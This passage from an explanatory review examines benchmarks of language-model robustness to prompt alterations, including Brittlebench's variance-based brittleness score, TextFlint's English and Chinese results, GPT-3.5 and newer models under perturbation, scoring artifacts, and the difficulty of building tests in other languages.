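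Brittlebench's main figure is the largest drop in each group of alterations. Adding an alteration to a group can raise this figure but never lower it. Brittlebench has six alterations in the group that changes words and three in each of the other groups, so the word group has more chances to produce a large drop.

Testing more alterations can make the largest drop bigger by chance alone. If no alteration had any real effect, but each score varied independently around the original with a standard deviation of one point, the largest of three drops would average about 0.8 points and the largest of six about 1.3. This effect cannot explain a drop of several points, but it could matter when two groups are close. The range, the worst case and the attack success rate also depend on how many versions the tester tries.

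### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench's brittleness score uses all the results rather than only the extremes. A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and partly because the model can answer one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. The score is the share of total variance that comes from differences between versions of the same question.

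In the derivation, a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Let *pᵢ* be the share of versions of item *i* that the model gets right, and let *p* be its accuracy over all items and versions.

1. The total variance is the average squared distance between a result and *p*. Because every result is 0 or 1, this equals *p*(1 − *p*).
2. Each distance is the sum of two others: result − *p* = (result − *pᵢ*) + (*pᵢ* − *p*).
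3. Squaring this sum produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the distances from *pᵢ* within each item cancel out.

The result is:

total variance = average of (*pᵢ* − *p*)² + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The first average is the item part, which is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is the prompt part, which is large when results change between versions. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total variance.

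The table works through four items under four conditions.

| Item | Results | *pᵢ* | (*pᵢ* − *p*)² | *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1.00 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 1010 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0000 | 0.00 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 4 | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| Average | 9 of 16 right | 0.5625 | 0.137 | 0.109 |

The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246, which matches the sum of the two parts. The brittleness score is 0.109 ÷ 0.246, or about 0.44.

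Item 3 adds nothing to the prompt part because the model always gets it wrong. The order of the results does not matter either, so 0101 would count the same as 1010. The score therefore measures instability, but not whether the alterations helped or harmed the model.

Model A has a brittleness score of 0.235 and Model B 0.230 for the original questions and their misspelt versions, although A had 12 flips and B had 20. The scores are close because Model A has both a smaller prompt part (0.030 against 0.050) and a smaller total variance (0.128 against 0.218).

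The same arithmetic can raise the score when a benchmark becomes easy. Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 items right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half their versions. The prompt part is 0.05 and the total variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.20. A later model always gets 78 right and two wrong, but is just as unstable on the other 20. The prompt part is still 0.05, but the total variance has fallen to 0.106, so the score rises to 0.47. The later model is no less stable, but it has fewer consistent failures, which makes the item part smaller.

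Romanou and colleagues use this saturation effect to explain high brittleness on the MMLU and GPQA test sets. The explanation is less convincing for GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, because guessing can also produce high brittleness. If a model guesses anew on each version of a question, no items are consistently easy or hard for it, so nearly all its variance is attributed to the prompt. A reader needs the model's accuracy as well as its brittleness score to distinguish saturation from guessing.

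To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the variance due to the prompt on each benchmark and divide by the sum of the total variances. This gives less weight to benchmarks that the model has nearly solved, because their total variance is small. The score depends on the chosen alterations, and harsher ones would raise it, so scores are comparable only between models tested with the same alterations.

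Brittlebench also runs each version only once, which leaves a third source of variation mixed in with the prompt part. A model that generates its answers with some randomness may give different answers to exactly the same prompt. With repeated runs, the full split would be:

total variance = item part + prompt part + run-to-run part

With one run per version, a result of 1010 could come from the wording changes or from chance. The measured prompt part of the variance includes both, so it is an upper bound on the variance caused by wording alone. It misses changes from one wrong answer to another, so it is not an upper bound on every kind of sensitivity.

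A model's answers can vary a lot between identical runs. Ok and colleagues gave three commercial models the same multiple-choice questions twice with the answer options in the same order, and also with the options reordered. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 16.8% of the questions when the order stayed the same and on 21.0% when it changed. For the other two models, repeating a question changed the answer about as often as reordering its options. A tester who saw only the reordered results could easily have blamed the order for changes that would have happened anyway.

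## What have the tests found, from BERT to recent language models?

In 2021, Gui and colleagues tested 95 models on TextFlint's altered test sets, in more than 67,000 evaluations. The models ranged from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word, to BERT and its successors. General language models now do much of the work these models did, so the scores are dated. They are still useful because each of the main tests was run on eight to ten models, which makes it easier to tell a weakness in one model from a problem with the test.

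### TextFlint's results in English

The table gives average scores across the models. The score is accuracy for sentiment and inference, and F1, which runs from 0 to 100, for named entity recognition and reading comprehension. In named entity recognition, F1 combines the share of the model's marked names that are correct with the share of the true names it found. In reading comprehension, F1 gives partial credit when the model's answer shares words with the gold answer.

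| Task | Transformation | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis (restaurant reviews) | RevTgt | 86.8 | 31.2 |
| | RevNon | 87.8 | 67.7 |
| | AddDiff | 86.8 | 66.6 |
| Named entity recognition (CoNLL 2003) | CrossCategory | 91.1 | 44.3 |
| | OOV | 91.1 | 64.3 |
| | SwapLonger | 91.1 | 65.1 |
| | EntTypos (misspelt names) | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| | ConcatSent | 91.1 | 89.5 |
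| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.0) | AddSentDiverse | 83.1 | 32.5 |
| | PerturbAnswer (rewords the text that holds the answer) | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| | ModifyPos (moves the answer within the passage) | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Natural language inference (MultiNLI) | NumWord | 86.0 | 50.6 |
| | AddSent (adds irrelevant text) | 87.1 | 61.5 |
| | SwapAnt | 88.6 | 65.3 |

RevTgt reverses the opinion about the aspect in question, so the correct answer changes. A model that kept its original answers would score at most 13%, because it could be right only on items it had first got wrong. The models averaged 31.2%, so they correctly changed their answers on at least 18% of the reviews, but they were still wrong on more than two thirds of them.

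Part of this fall comes from the mix of answers in the test set. About 76% of the original reviews were positive about the aspect, against 17% after the reversal. These percentages can be inferred from the paper's results for models retrained on altered data, because some of those scores fit a program that gives every review the same label. A program that always answered "positive" would therefore fall from 76% to 17%. Three of the ten models scored between 17.7% and 19.3% on the reversed reviews, barely better than that program, so they had probably learned to favour the most common answer.

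Gui and colleagues conclude that pre-training, in which a model first learns from large amounts of general text, makes models more robust. They cite results on AddDiff, which adds a new aspect with the opposite sentiment to a review. BERT+aspect fell from 90.3% to 81.6%, while a plain LSTM fell from 84.4% to 44.6%. Some of their other results don't fit this conclusion. TD-LSTM, which had no such pre-training, scored 81.4% on the same altered reviews, while plain BERT scored only 56.0%. Under RevNon, which reverses the opinions about the other aspects, the three BERT models were among the four worst. The models' names suggest that plain BERT may not have received the aspect as part of its input. If so, it could not know which opinion to report, and part of its failure was due to the test set-up.

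In named entity recognition, CrossCategory, which uses names such as "Washington" that can belong to several categories, cut the average score by half. ConcatSent, which joins unrelated texts, made almost no difference. This pattern would arise if the models relied mainly on the name and little on the surrounding words, because an ambiguous name would then lower their scores but extra text would not.

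However, all ten models scored between 41.3 and 47.2 under CrossCategory, although their designs differed widely. Their scores on unfamiliar names (OOV) ranged from 43.6 to 73.5. The narrow CrossCategory range could also mean that many of the altered sentences no longer contained enough information to determine the category. Scores from human readers would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report any.

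In the reading comprehension tests, moving the answer to another place in the passage lowered scores by about one point, so the models were not simply choosing answers by position. Adding a sentence that resembles the answer but concerns somebody else lowered scores by 50 points, which suggests that the models relied on matching words from the question. A high score on the original passages did little to prevent this drop. BERT scored higher than an older model, DrQA, on the original passages (87.1 against 79.6), but lower with the added sentence (32.5 against 40.6). The scores with the added sentence do not predict results on ordinary passages, which seldom contain a sentence written to imitate the question.

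NumWord, which replaces a number in a sentence pair, caused the largest average fall in natural language inference scores. Gui and colleagues attribute this to the numerical reasoning it requires. All the NumWord scores are multiples of 1/775, so the test probably had 775 items, taken from a set of nearly 10,000. The result applies only to sentence pairs that contain numbers, and some of the fall may come from gold labels that a careful reader would dispute. SwapAnt's scores are consistent with a set of only 255 items, which would give each model's score on the altered items a margin of error of about six points.

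### Two claims that the tables do not support

Gui and colleagues report in their abstract that BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on tasks such as aspect-based sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and natural language inference. For each task, the table shows the largest fall for the base-sized BERT models in the paper's main results.

| Task | Transformation | Original → altered | Drop in points | Relative drop |
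|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | RevTgt | 90.4 → 37.2 | 53.3 | 59% |
| Named entity recognition | CrossCategory | 91.4 → 44.4 | 47.0 | 51% |
| Natural language inference | NumWord | 83.0 → 49.2 | 33.8 | 41% |

The claim holds for sentiment by either measure. It holds for names only as a relative drop, and only for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. It holds by neither measure for inference, where BERT fell from 83.0% to 44.3%, a relative drop of 47%, even when the testers combined NumWord with synonym swaps. One of TextFlint's other inference sets might show a larger fall, but the paper does not include one.

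Gui and colleagues also tested a name recognition model called TENER on unfamiliar names, on spelling errors, and on both together. They report that its score fell by 20.2 points with unfamiliar names, 11.0 with spelling errors, and 45.6 with both, which is 14.4 points more than the two separate drops combined.

The figure of 20.2 appears to belong to another model. In the main results for named entity recognition, TENER's score fell from 91.35 to 55.67 on unfamiliar names, a drop of 35.7 points. The table of combinations gives TENER the values that the main results give Pooled-Flair, and six other models also have another model's values. The main results are more likely to be right, because TENER's original score there is almost the same under four of the five transformations. With the corrected figure, the separate drops add up to 46.7 points, slightly more than the combined drop.

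The mix-up does not affect the averages, which show the same pattern. Across the ten name recognition models, the two changes lowered scores by 26.7 and 13.6 points separately and by 32.2 together. For inference, NumWord and synonym swaps lowered scores by 35.4 and 6.5 points separately and by 37.7 together. Combining two changes usually lowered scores more than either change alone, but by less than the sum of the separate drops. This is unsurprising, since an item that a model would miss under either change counts only once in the combined drop.

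### Subpopulations, women's names and commercial services

Selecting parts of the unaltered MultiNLI set produced much smaller differences than altering it. The table gives average accuracy for eight models.

| Property | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the text | Most predictable fifth: 86.9 | Least predictable fifth: 86.3 |
| Length | Shortest fifth: 88.1 | Longest fifth: 85.3 |
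| Type of phrase | Contains a negation: 88.3 | Contains a question word: 85.4 |
| Gendered words | Male: 86.0 | Female: 88.0 |

None of the gaps exceeds three points, and they may only reflect harder items in one group. The results suggest that these models coped with ordinary variation in length and fluency, and that negation as such was not a problem on this test set. However, many negated items may have been easy because the people who wrote inference data often used negation to write contradictions, as Gururangan and colleagues found.

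The results on gender seem to conflict. The models did slightly better on texts with female words, but when TextFlint replaced the names in inference and coreference tests with women's names, accuracy fell by roughly ten points. (Coreference means working out which words refer to the same person or thing.) Gui and colleagues suggest that women's names may have been missing from the training data. But they report no matching run with men's names, so the drop could come from changing the names, whatever their gender. A fair test of bias would replace every name twice, once with a woman's and once with a man's, and compare the results.

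TextFlint's developers also tested the name recognition services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold. They counted only names of people, locations and organisations, because the services' categories differed from those in the test set.

| Service | Original | CrossCategory | OOV | SwapLonger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 69.7 | 33.0 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Google | 59.1 | 28.3 | 48.5 | 53.4 |
| Microsoft | 82.7 | 43.4 | 60.2 | 52.5 |

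The services' scores fell by about half under CrossCategory, much like those of the research models. Misspelt names lowered their scores by an average of seven points. Microsoft's service had by far the best original score but the worst score on long names.

Low scores on the original text sometimes reflected different labelling rules rather than poor recognition. Gui and colleagues examined 100 errors and found that Google's service often marked names inside longer names, which the test set does not label. Amazon's service recognised people well but confused locations with organisations. A mismatch in labelling rules lowers a service's score before the text is altered, so comparing its later drop in score with another service's can be misleading.

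### GPT-3.5 on TextFlint's alterations

*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examined whether general language models, which do not need separate training for each task, share the weaknesses of models that do. The researchers, a Fudan University group that overlaps with TextFlint's developers and is not the team behind RobTest, applied 66 TextFlint transformations to 21 test sets, with about 116,000 items in all. Their main model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. They prompted it with either no worked examples or a few, and averaged the results over three prompts for each task.

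The table shows F1 scores on SQuAD 1.1 when AddSentDiverse adds its misleading sentence.

| Model | Original | With the misleading sentence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 66.8 | 55.6 | 11.3 |
| text-davinci-003, one example | 88.2 | 70.8 | 17.5 |
| text-davinci-003, three examples | 89.6 | 68.0 | 21.6 |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3), three examples | 85.4 | 65.9 | 19.6 |
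| BERT | 87.1 | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| LUKE, the best of the task-trained models | 95.2 | 57.5 | 37.7 |

Given three examples, GPT-3.5 did about as well as BERT on the original passages and more than twice as well on the altered ones. This may be because BERT was trained on SQuAD, where matching words between the question and passage usually finds the answer, while GPT-3.5 did not learn the task from that dataset alone. The older GPT-3 had a similar drop in performance, so the advantage did not begin with GPT-3.5.

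The advantage was also limited to changes in the passage. When the testers reworded the text that held the answer, GPT-3.5 lost 2.7 points and BERT 11.7. When they reworded the question by translating it into another language and back, the drops were almost equal, at 7.5 and 7.7. When a masked language model replaced words in the question, GPT-3.5 lost 9.6 points and BERT 7.7. Some of these new questions may have had different answers from the originals, which would lower any model's score.

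Without examples, the scores depended heavily on the prompt. The standard deviation between the three prompts was 9.8 points on the original passages and 10.0 on the altered ones, so changing the prompt could move the score about as much as adding the misleading sentence, which lowered it by 11.3 points. The drop may have varied less than the scores, because a prompt that did badly on the original passages probably also did badly on the altered ones. With three examples, the standard deviation on the original passages fell to 0.4 points. The testers had picked the three best prompts they could find, so ordinary users' prompts would probably vary more.

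Results were worse on other tasks, with Chen and colleagues reporting average performance drops of up to 35.7% in natural language inference and 43.6% in sentiment analysis. GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to NumWord than the task-trained models. Worked examples made GPT-3.5 more robust in aspect-based sentiment analysis but less robust in inference.

### Brittlebench's results for newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open ones from the Llama and Qwen families. The figures come from the October 2026 revision of their paper; earlier versions gave different headline figures. The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice test sets, with no worked examples in the prompts, and then the largest drop in points within each group of alterations.

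| Model | Original accuracy | Changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
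| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These drops are much smaller than TextFlint's largest, but the difference does not measure how much models have improved. TextFlint's largest drops came from tests that changed the correct answer, made names ambiguous or added a misleading sentence, and Brittlebench has no such tests. TextFlint's test with misspelt names, where the average drop was 9.1 points, is a closer match, but the tasks and the amount of damage to the text still differ.

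The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, comes from one small model and one alteration. Adding five quotation marks before and after the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points. The same change lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.8. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points. Extra spaces and blank lines around the text slightly improved Claude's score.

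Changes to words lowered every model's score by a similar amount, from 6.5 to 9.4 points, and larger models did only a little better. Claude's biggest loss came from runs of one to ten extra spaces, which Brittlebench inserts after about a tenth of the characters. Typing errors lowered its score by 4.3 points, deleting common words by 4.6, and adding spaces around punctuation by only 0.2.

The size of these losses also varies between test sets. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six sets, the 95% interval for the loss from changes to words ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The roughly 5% of items that may be invalid could explain much of Claude's loss from typing errors, but not GPT-5's 9.3-point loss.

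All 12 alterations other than padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including the spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected the other models. A persona or an emotional phrase lowered it by about four points, and each kind of paraphrase by between 4.6 and 5.7. Such a uniform loss could mean that GPT-5 is sensitive to almost any change, or it could come from some difference between the original run and most of the later ones. With only one run per version, there is no way to check.

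Paraphrasing had little effect on most of the other models, and it raised the average scores of the two Llama 3.1 models by about two to three points. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's rewording may have made the questions easier, so these results do not show that the models would handle questions reworded by people.

Some of the largest drops in score were on tasks with longer answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen3 32B scored 37.2% on the original prompts and 0.9% on prompts with altered words. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the errors into their programs, for example by writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the programs would not run even if their logic was sound.

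On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points. Added context lowered Qwen's score by 11.3 points and raised Llama's by 11.8. The effect of an alteration can thus depend on the model as well as the task. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration often changed the open models' ranking.

### Does reasoning help, and do alterations add up?

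Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, might let a model repair a damaged question. Romanou and colleagues tested this only on Claude Opus 4.5, with typing errors, deleted common words and extra spaces.

| | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With chain of thought | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

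Chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy on both the original and altered questions, but it reduced the 2.79-point drop between them by only 0.41 points. The paper reports this as a 17% reduction, but it is about 15%. Across 83,870 questions, reasoning changed 4.1% of the answers from wrong to right and 1.7% from right to wrong. Its benefit was therefore mostly general, and only a small part was specific to altered questions.

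Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when altering the question does not damage the reasoning itself. GPT-5 rated each piece of reasoning from 0 to 100, and its ratings were two to three points lower for altered questions. Correct answers tended to have higher-rated reasoning. Their explanation is plausible, but GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer to each question. It may have given lower ratings to reasoning that led to a different answer, even though it was told to ignore whether the answer was right. The link between highly rated reasoning and correct answers may therefore be partly a product of the grading method.

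The paper also tests alterations in pairs, but only on Qwen3 8B with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single alteration, and reversing their order could change the result. The second alteration rarely undid the damage from the first. This matters because real prompts can contain several flaws at once. But Qwen3 8B was unusually sensitive to quotation marks, so the result may not apply to other models.

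In a separate test, the researchers increased the number of flaws in each prompt for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Scores fell steadily as typing errors increased. Adding more spaces and blank lines made little difference, while adding more quotation marks caused sharper falls.

### Results from smaller and older models

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Phi. The paper was published in September 2026 but covers older models, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems. The study is useful mainly because it varies the amount of damage and also alters the answer options.

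The testers introduced typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU, scores fell as the share of damaged words rose. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell the most, by 10.6% under typing errors. Across three runs with different random errors, MMLU scores had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

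On GPQA, typing errors had no clear effect. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighed the errors. A simpler explanation may be that small models were already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. The same may be true of Gemma 2 2B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Kodavali and Singh describe the model as resilient because it held its score on that test.

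Model size did not predict robustness in this group. Phi-4, the largest model, lost 9.8% on a set of reasoning stories called MUSR, while some much smaller models improved slightly. The authors attribute the drop to the Phi models' reliance on synthetic training text, which contains few natural errors. They did not test this explanation, and the models differ in many other ways.

Changes to the answer options had mixed effects:

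- Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised accuracy on most test sets, perhaps because it left one fewer plausible wrong answer.
- Replacing a wrong option with "All of the above" lowered accuracy on MMLU and MUSR.
- Replacing the correct option with "None of these", so that this became the right answer, caused the largest falls on every set except MUSR.

The last of these is an answer-changing test, and its results suggest that many models looked for a familiar answer and could not reject all the options. MUSR showed the opposite result because the models favoured "None of these" whenever a question had only two or three options, and in this test that was the correct answer. One published example also shows the options in a new order after the replacement, so some of the measured effect may come from reordering.

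The testers also changed instructions, such as by asking for four different responses where the original prompt asked for two. Performance fell by 2.85% on average, and models trained to follow instructions did better than base models.

A smaller study found that rewording can raise scores. In *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination*, Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus 40 questions from each of three reasoning tasks. On the task of ordering objects from clues, Claude's F1 score rose from 40.0% to 82.3% after GPT-4 reworded the questions. A rewording that only preserved the meaning would be unlikely to double a score. GPT-4 may have made the clues clearer, or the new wording may have changed the form of Claude's answers. Because the study used few questions and old models, its result is best taken as a warning that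 altering a test can make it easier.

Evidence on newer models is narrower. Brittlebench tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results do not represent the model at full strength. Ok and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-6 Luna, but only by reordering answer options.

### How much of the drop comes from the scoring?

A model can give the right answer and still receive no credit because the answer is in an unexpected form. If option B is "Paris" and the scoring program looks for the letter B, it may mark the answer "Paris" wrong. Changing the prompt can change the form of an answer without changing whether it is correct. *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from this kind of rigid scoring.

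The objection hardly applies to TextFlint's 2021 results for sentiment and inference, because those models chose from a fixed list of labels, so the program could read every answer. It applies much more to GPT-3.5. In one sentiment test with two labels, positive and negative, the model often answered "neutral", which lowered its score. On SQuAD without examples, it had an F1 score of 66.8 but matched the gold answer exactly only 42.8% of the time. Three examples raised these figures to 89.6 and 77.9, probably in part by showing the model how short its answers should be.

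Brittlebench's design partly answers the objection. On multiple-choice questions, a fixed instruction lets the model reason freely and then put a letter inside an answer tag. The program reads only that letter, so a synonym or a longer explanation does not lower the score. Results for Qwen3 32B also suggest that scoring is not the whole cause, since it lost 7.5 points under typing errors and at most 0.5 under paraphrasing with the same instruction and scoring rule.

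A missing or malformed tag could still turn a correct answer into an error, and several results suggest that this happened:

- With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B to 10.7% and blank lines to 12.8%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably often failed to give a readable answer.
- GPT-5 scored lower on the original questions than Qwen3 4B, a very small model. Minimal reasoning may explain some of this, but unreadable answers could too.
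- On GSM8K, where Brittlebench uses the test program's standard scoring, added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by almost 12 points. A persona or an encouraging phrase is more likely to have changed the form of its answers than its arithmetic.

In the chain-of-thought study, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which they could not extract an answer, so its results give a rough idea of how much accuracy drops when unreadable answers are left out. Claude's original accuracy was 92.0%, against 78.6% in the main results, and its average drop under the same three alterations was 2.8 points, against 5.1. The researchers do not explain the difference. Unreadable answers may be responsible, but the two averages also seem to weight the test sets differently, since the chain-of-thought figures pool all the questions and the main results average over six sets of unequal size.

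A drop of 2.8 points among readable answers still suggests that typing errors and similar damage affect a strong model's choices, although some of those questions may have been invalid. For the weaker open models, scoring could account for a much larger share of the drop, especially under padding. Brittlebench could resolve much of this uncertainty by reporting, for each model and alteration, how many answers were wrong and how many the program could not read.

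## What do the toolkits measure in languages other than English?

The results so far come from English texts, although TextFlint's full title describes it as a "multilingual" toolkit. In 2021, Gui and colleagues used that word for two languages, English and Chinese, and said that others were under development. None seems to have been added, since a copy of TextFlint's documentation from June 2026 lists text-processing modules only for English and Chinese.

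### TextFlint's Chinese tests

The Chinese results in the paper cover one task, word segmentation, and TextFlint's transformations for it make the boundaries between words harder to find.

SwapName changes a name so that its first character forms a false word with the character before it. The sentence 我朝小明挥了挥手 means "I waved at Xiao Ming", where 朝 means "towards" and 小明 is the name. SwapName replaces 小明 with 向明 (Xiang Ming), because 朝 and 向 together form 朝向, another word for "towards". The correct division is still 朝 | 向明, but a program may divide the characters as 朝向 | 明. The example is less clear-cut than Gui and colleagues suggest, because the second division also gives a readable sentence, "I waved towards Ming", although a one-character name is less usual.

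SwapVerb uses reduplication, the repetition of a word. Chinese speakers can double many one-character verbs without changing the basic meaning, so 看 ("look") can become 看看, 看一看 or 看了看. The gold label depends on convention, since annotators could count 看一看 as one word or three.

SwapAcronym replaces a short form with its full form, such as 中国 ("China") with 中华人民共和国 ("People's Republic of China"). The results table appears to list it as SwapContraction. The table gives average F1 scores for eight segmentation programs on CTB6, a collection of Chinese texts with marked word boundaries.

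| Transformation | What changes | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwapName | A name, so that a false word appears | 91.5 | 88.4 | 3.2 |
| SwapVerb | A verb, by repetition | 89.8 | 85.6 | 4.2 |
| SwapNum | A number, often for a longer expression | 91.8 | 86.9 | 4.9 |
| SwapContraction | A short name, for its full form | 92.3 | 86.4 | 5.8 |
| SwapSyn | A word, for a synonym | 91.7 | 89.3 | 2.4 |

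These drops are smaller than TextFlint's English ones, but the score counts every word in a sentence, and most of the words have not changed. If one wrong boundary makes two words wrong in a 20-word sentence, the sentence's F1 score falls to 90. An average drop of 3.2 points would then mean that the programs output the false word in about a third of the sentences.

Sub-CWS, the program with the best original scores, also lost the most points under SwapContraction (7.0). Two others lost more than seven points under SwapNum, and the remaining six lost between 3.7 and 4.7.

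Current language models usually use a tokeniser instead of a separate segmentation step, so these results reveal little about them. The tokeniser divides the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters.

### Why an English transformation cannot simply be reused

To replace a word with a synonym, a program has to find the words in the text, choose a replacement and make sure the rest of the sentence still fits. Each step needs resources for the language of the text.

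Chinese, unlike English, is written without spaces between words, so a segmentation program has to find the words before the toolkit can transform them. If the program puts a boundary in the wrong place, the transformation may replace half a word.

Typing errors depend on the keyboard, so each layout needs its own table of neighbouring keys. In Chinese, people typically type the pronunciation in Latin letters (Pinyin) and then pick the characters from a list. If they mistype the pronunciation or pick the wrong characters, the mistake in the finished text doesn't look like a slip between neighbouring letters. For this reason, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) left Chinese out of their typing-error tool in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*.

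Some mistakes are specific to a language's spelling system. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) includes two kinds from Polish. Leaving out diacritics, the marks added to letters, can turn "kąt" (angle) into "kat" (executioner). Confusing "rz" with "ż", which sound the same, can turn "morze" (sea) into "może" (maybe).

Synonym swaps require a database of related words. Polish has a counterpart to WordNet called Słowosieć, but a tester working in a language without such a database would have to build one or skip the transformation.

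When a toolkit replaces a word, the new word may not agree grammatically with the rest of the sentence. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) gives the French example "Juliette est grande", which has to become "Julien est grand" when the name changes. In Slovak, changing a number may require changing the noun too, because nouns have separate forms for one, for two to four, and for five or more. A program cannot negate a Swahili sentence by inserting a separate "not", because Swahili expresses negation inside the verb.

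Checking the result is harder too, because GPT-2, which TextFlint's Validator uses, learned mainly from English and would probably judge Polish or Swahili poorly.

### Translating CheckList

*XTREME-R* (2021), a set of tests for multilingual models, extends CheckList by translating its templates to create MultiCheckList. Translating about 550 words of templates and slot values into 49 languages cost $4,360, or about $89 per language. Russian required 1,043 words because it needed additional templates. MultiCheckList has 200 generated test cases for each category in each language.

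K, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual CheckList*, tried to automate the translation of templates:

1. A program fills an English template with every combination of values and sends the resulting sentences to a translation service.
2. It compares the translations. Where several share the words before and after a gap but differ within it, the differing words become the values of a new slot.
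3. It keeps a small set of templates that can generate the translated sentences.

On average, one English template produced about three Hindi templates, partly because Hindi verbs change with gender and tense. The program does not take the meaning of words into account, so it can also group sentences into templates badly. Given sentences about Las Vegas, Las Palmas, New York and New Delhi, it may make one slot for all four cities or separate templates beginning with "Las" and "New".

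For Hindi, K and colleagues compared this method with three others, each carried out by two software developers who were native speakers. They tested XLM-R, a multilingual model, which they had trained for both tasks on English data only. The table gives averages over the two developers.

| | Written from scratch | Templates translated by hand | Automatic templates, corrected by hand | Automatic templates, uncorrected |
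|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment templates | 17 | 44.5 | 86 | 105 |
| Minutes of human work per sentiment template | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Failure rate, sentiment | 6.7% | 16.5% | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| Failure rate, inference | 60.3% | 53.4% | 45.1% | 48.4% |

The same model's failure rate on Hindi sentiment varied almost threefold depending on how people had made the tests. On inference, the order was reversed, with tests written from scratch producing the most failures. Comparing Hindi with another language therefore requires tests made the same way in both. K and colleagues treat a high failure rate as a sign of a useful test suite, but acknowledge that a model may also fail because a sentence is ungrammatical.

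Correcting automatic templates took the least time per template but probably the most overall, because there were so many. Multiplying the averages gives about 90 minutes for writing or translating the sentiment templates and about 150 for correcting the automatic ones.

About a third of the automatic templates needed substantial editing or removal. One mistranslation rendered "the service is poor" in Hindi with the word "garib", which means short of money. The developers who wrote tests from scratch used Indian names, while the other methods kept Western ones.

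K and colleagues then generated sentiment tests automatically in nine more languages. XLM-R's average failure rate was 41% on the original English tests, 44% in French, 52% in Gujarati and 59% in Swahili. The averages hide large differences between types of test:

- On fairness, the model failed at least 85% of the tests in every language, and English had the highest rate, at 94%.
- On changes over time, it failed 2% in English, 5% in Russian, 35% in Gujarati and 38% in Swahili.

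Native speakers corrected the templates in French, Gujarati and Swahili. In Gujarati, the failure rate on vocabulary tests fell from 39% to 29% after correction. The English rate was 24%, so correction removed about two thirds of the apparent gap between the languages. In Swahili, correction lowered the failure rate on vocabulary tests by about eight percentage points but raised the rate on tests of changes over time by six.

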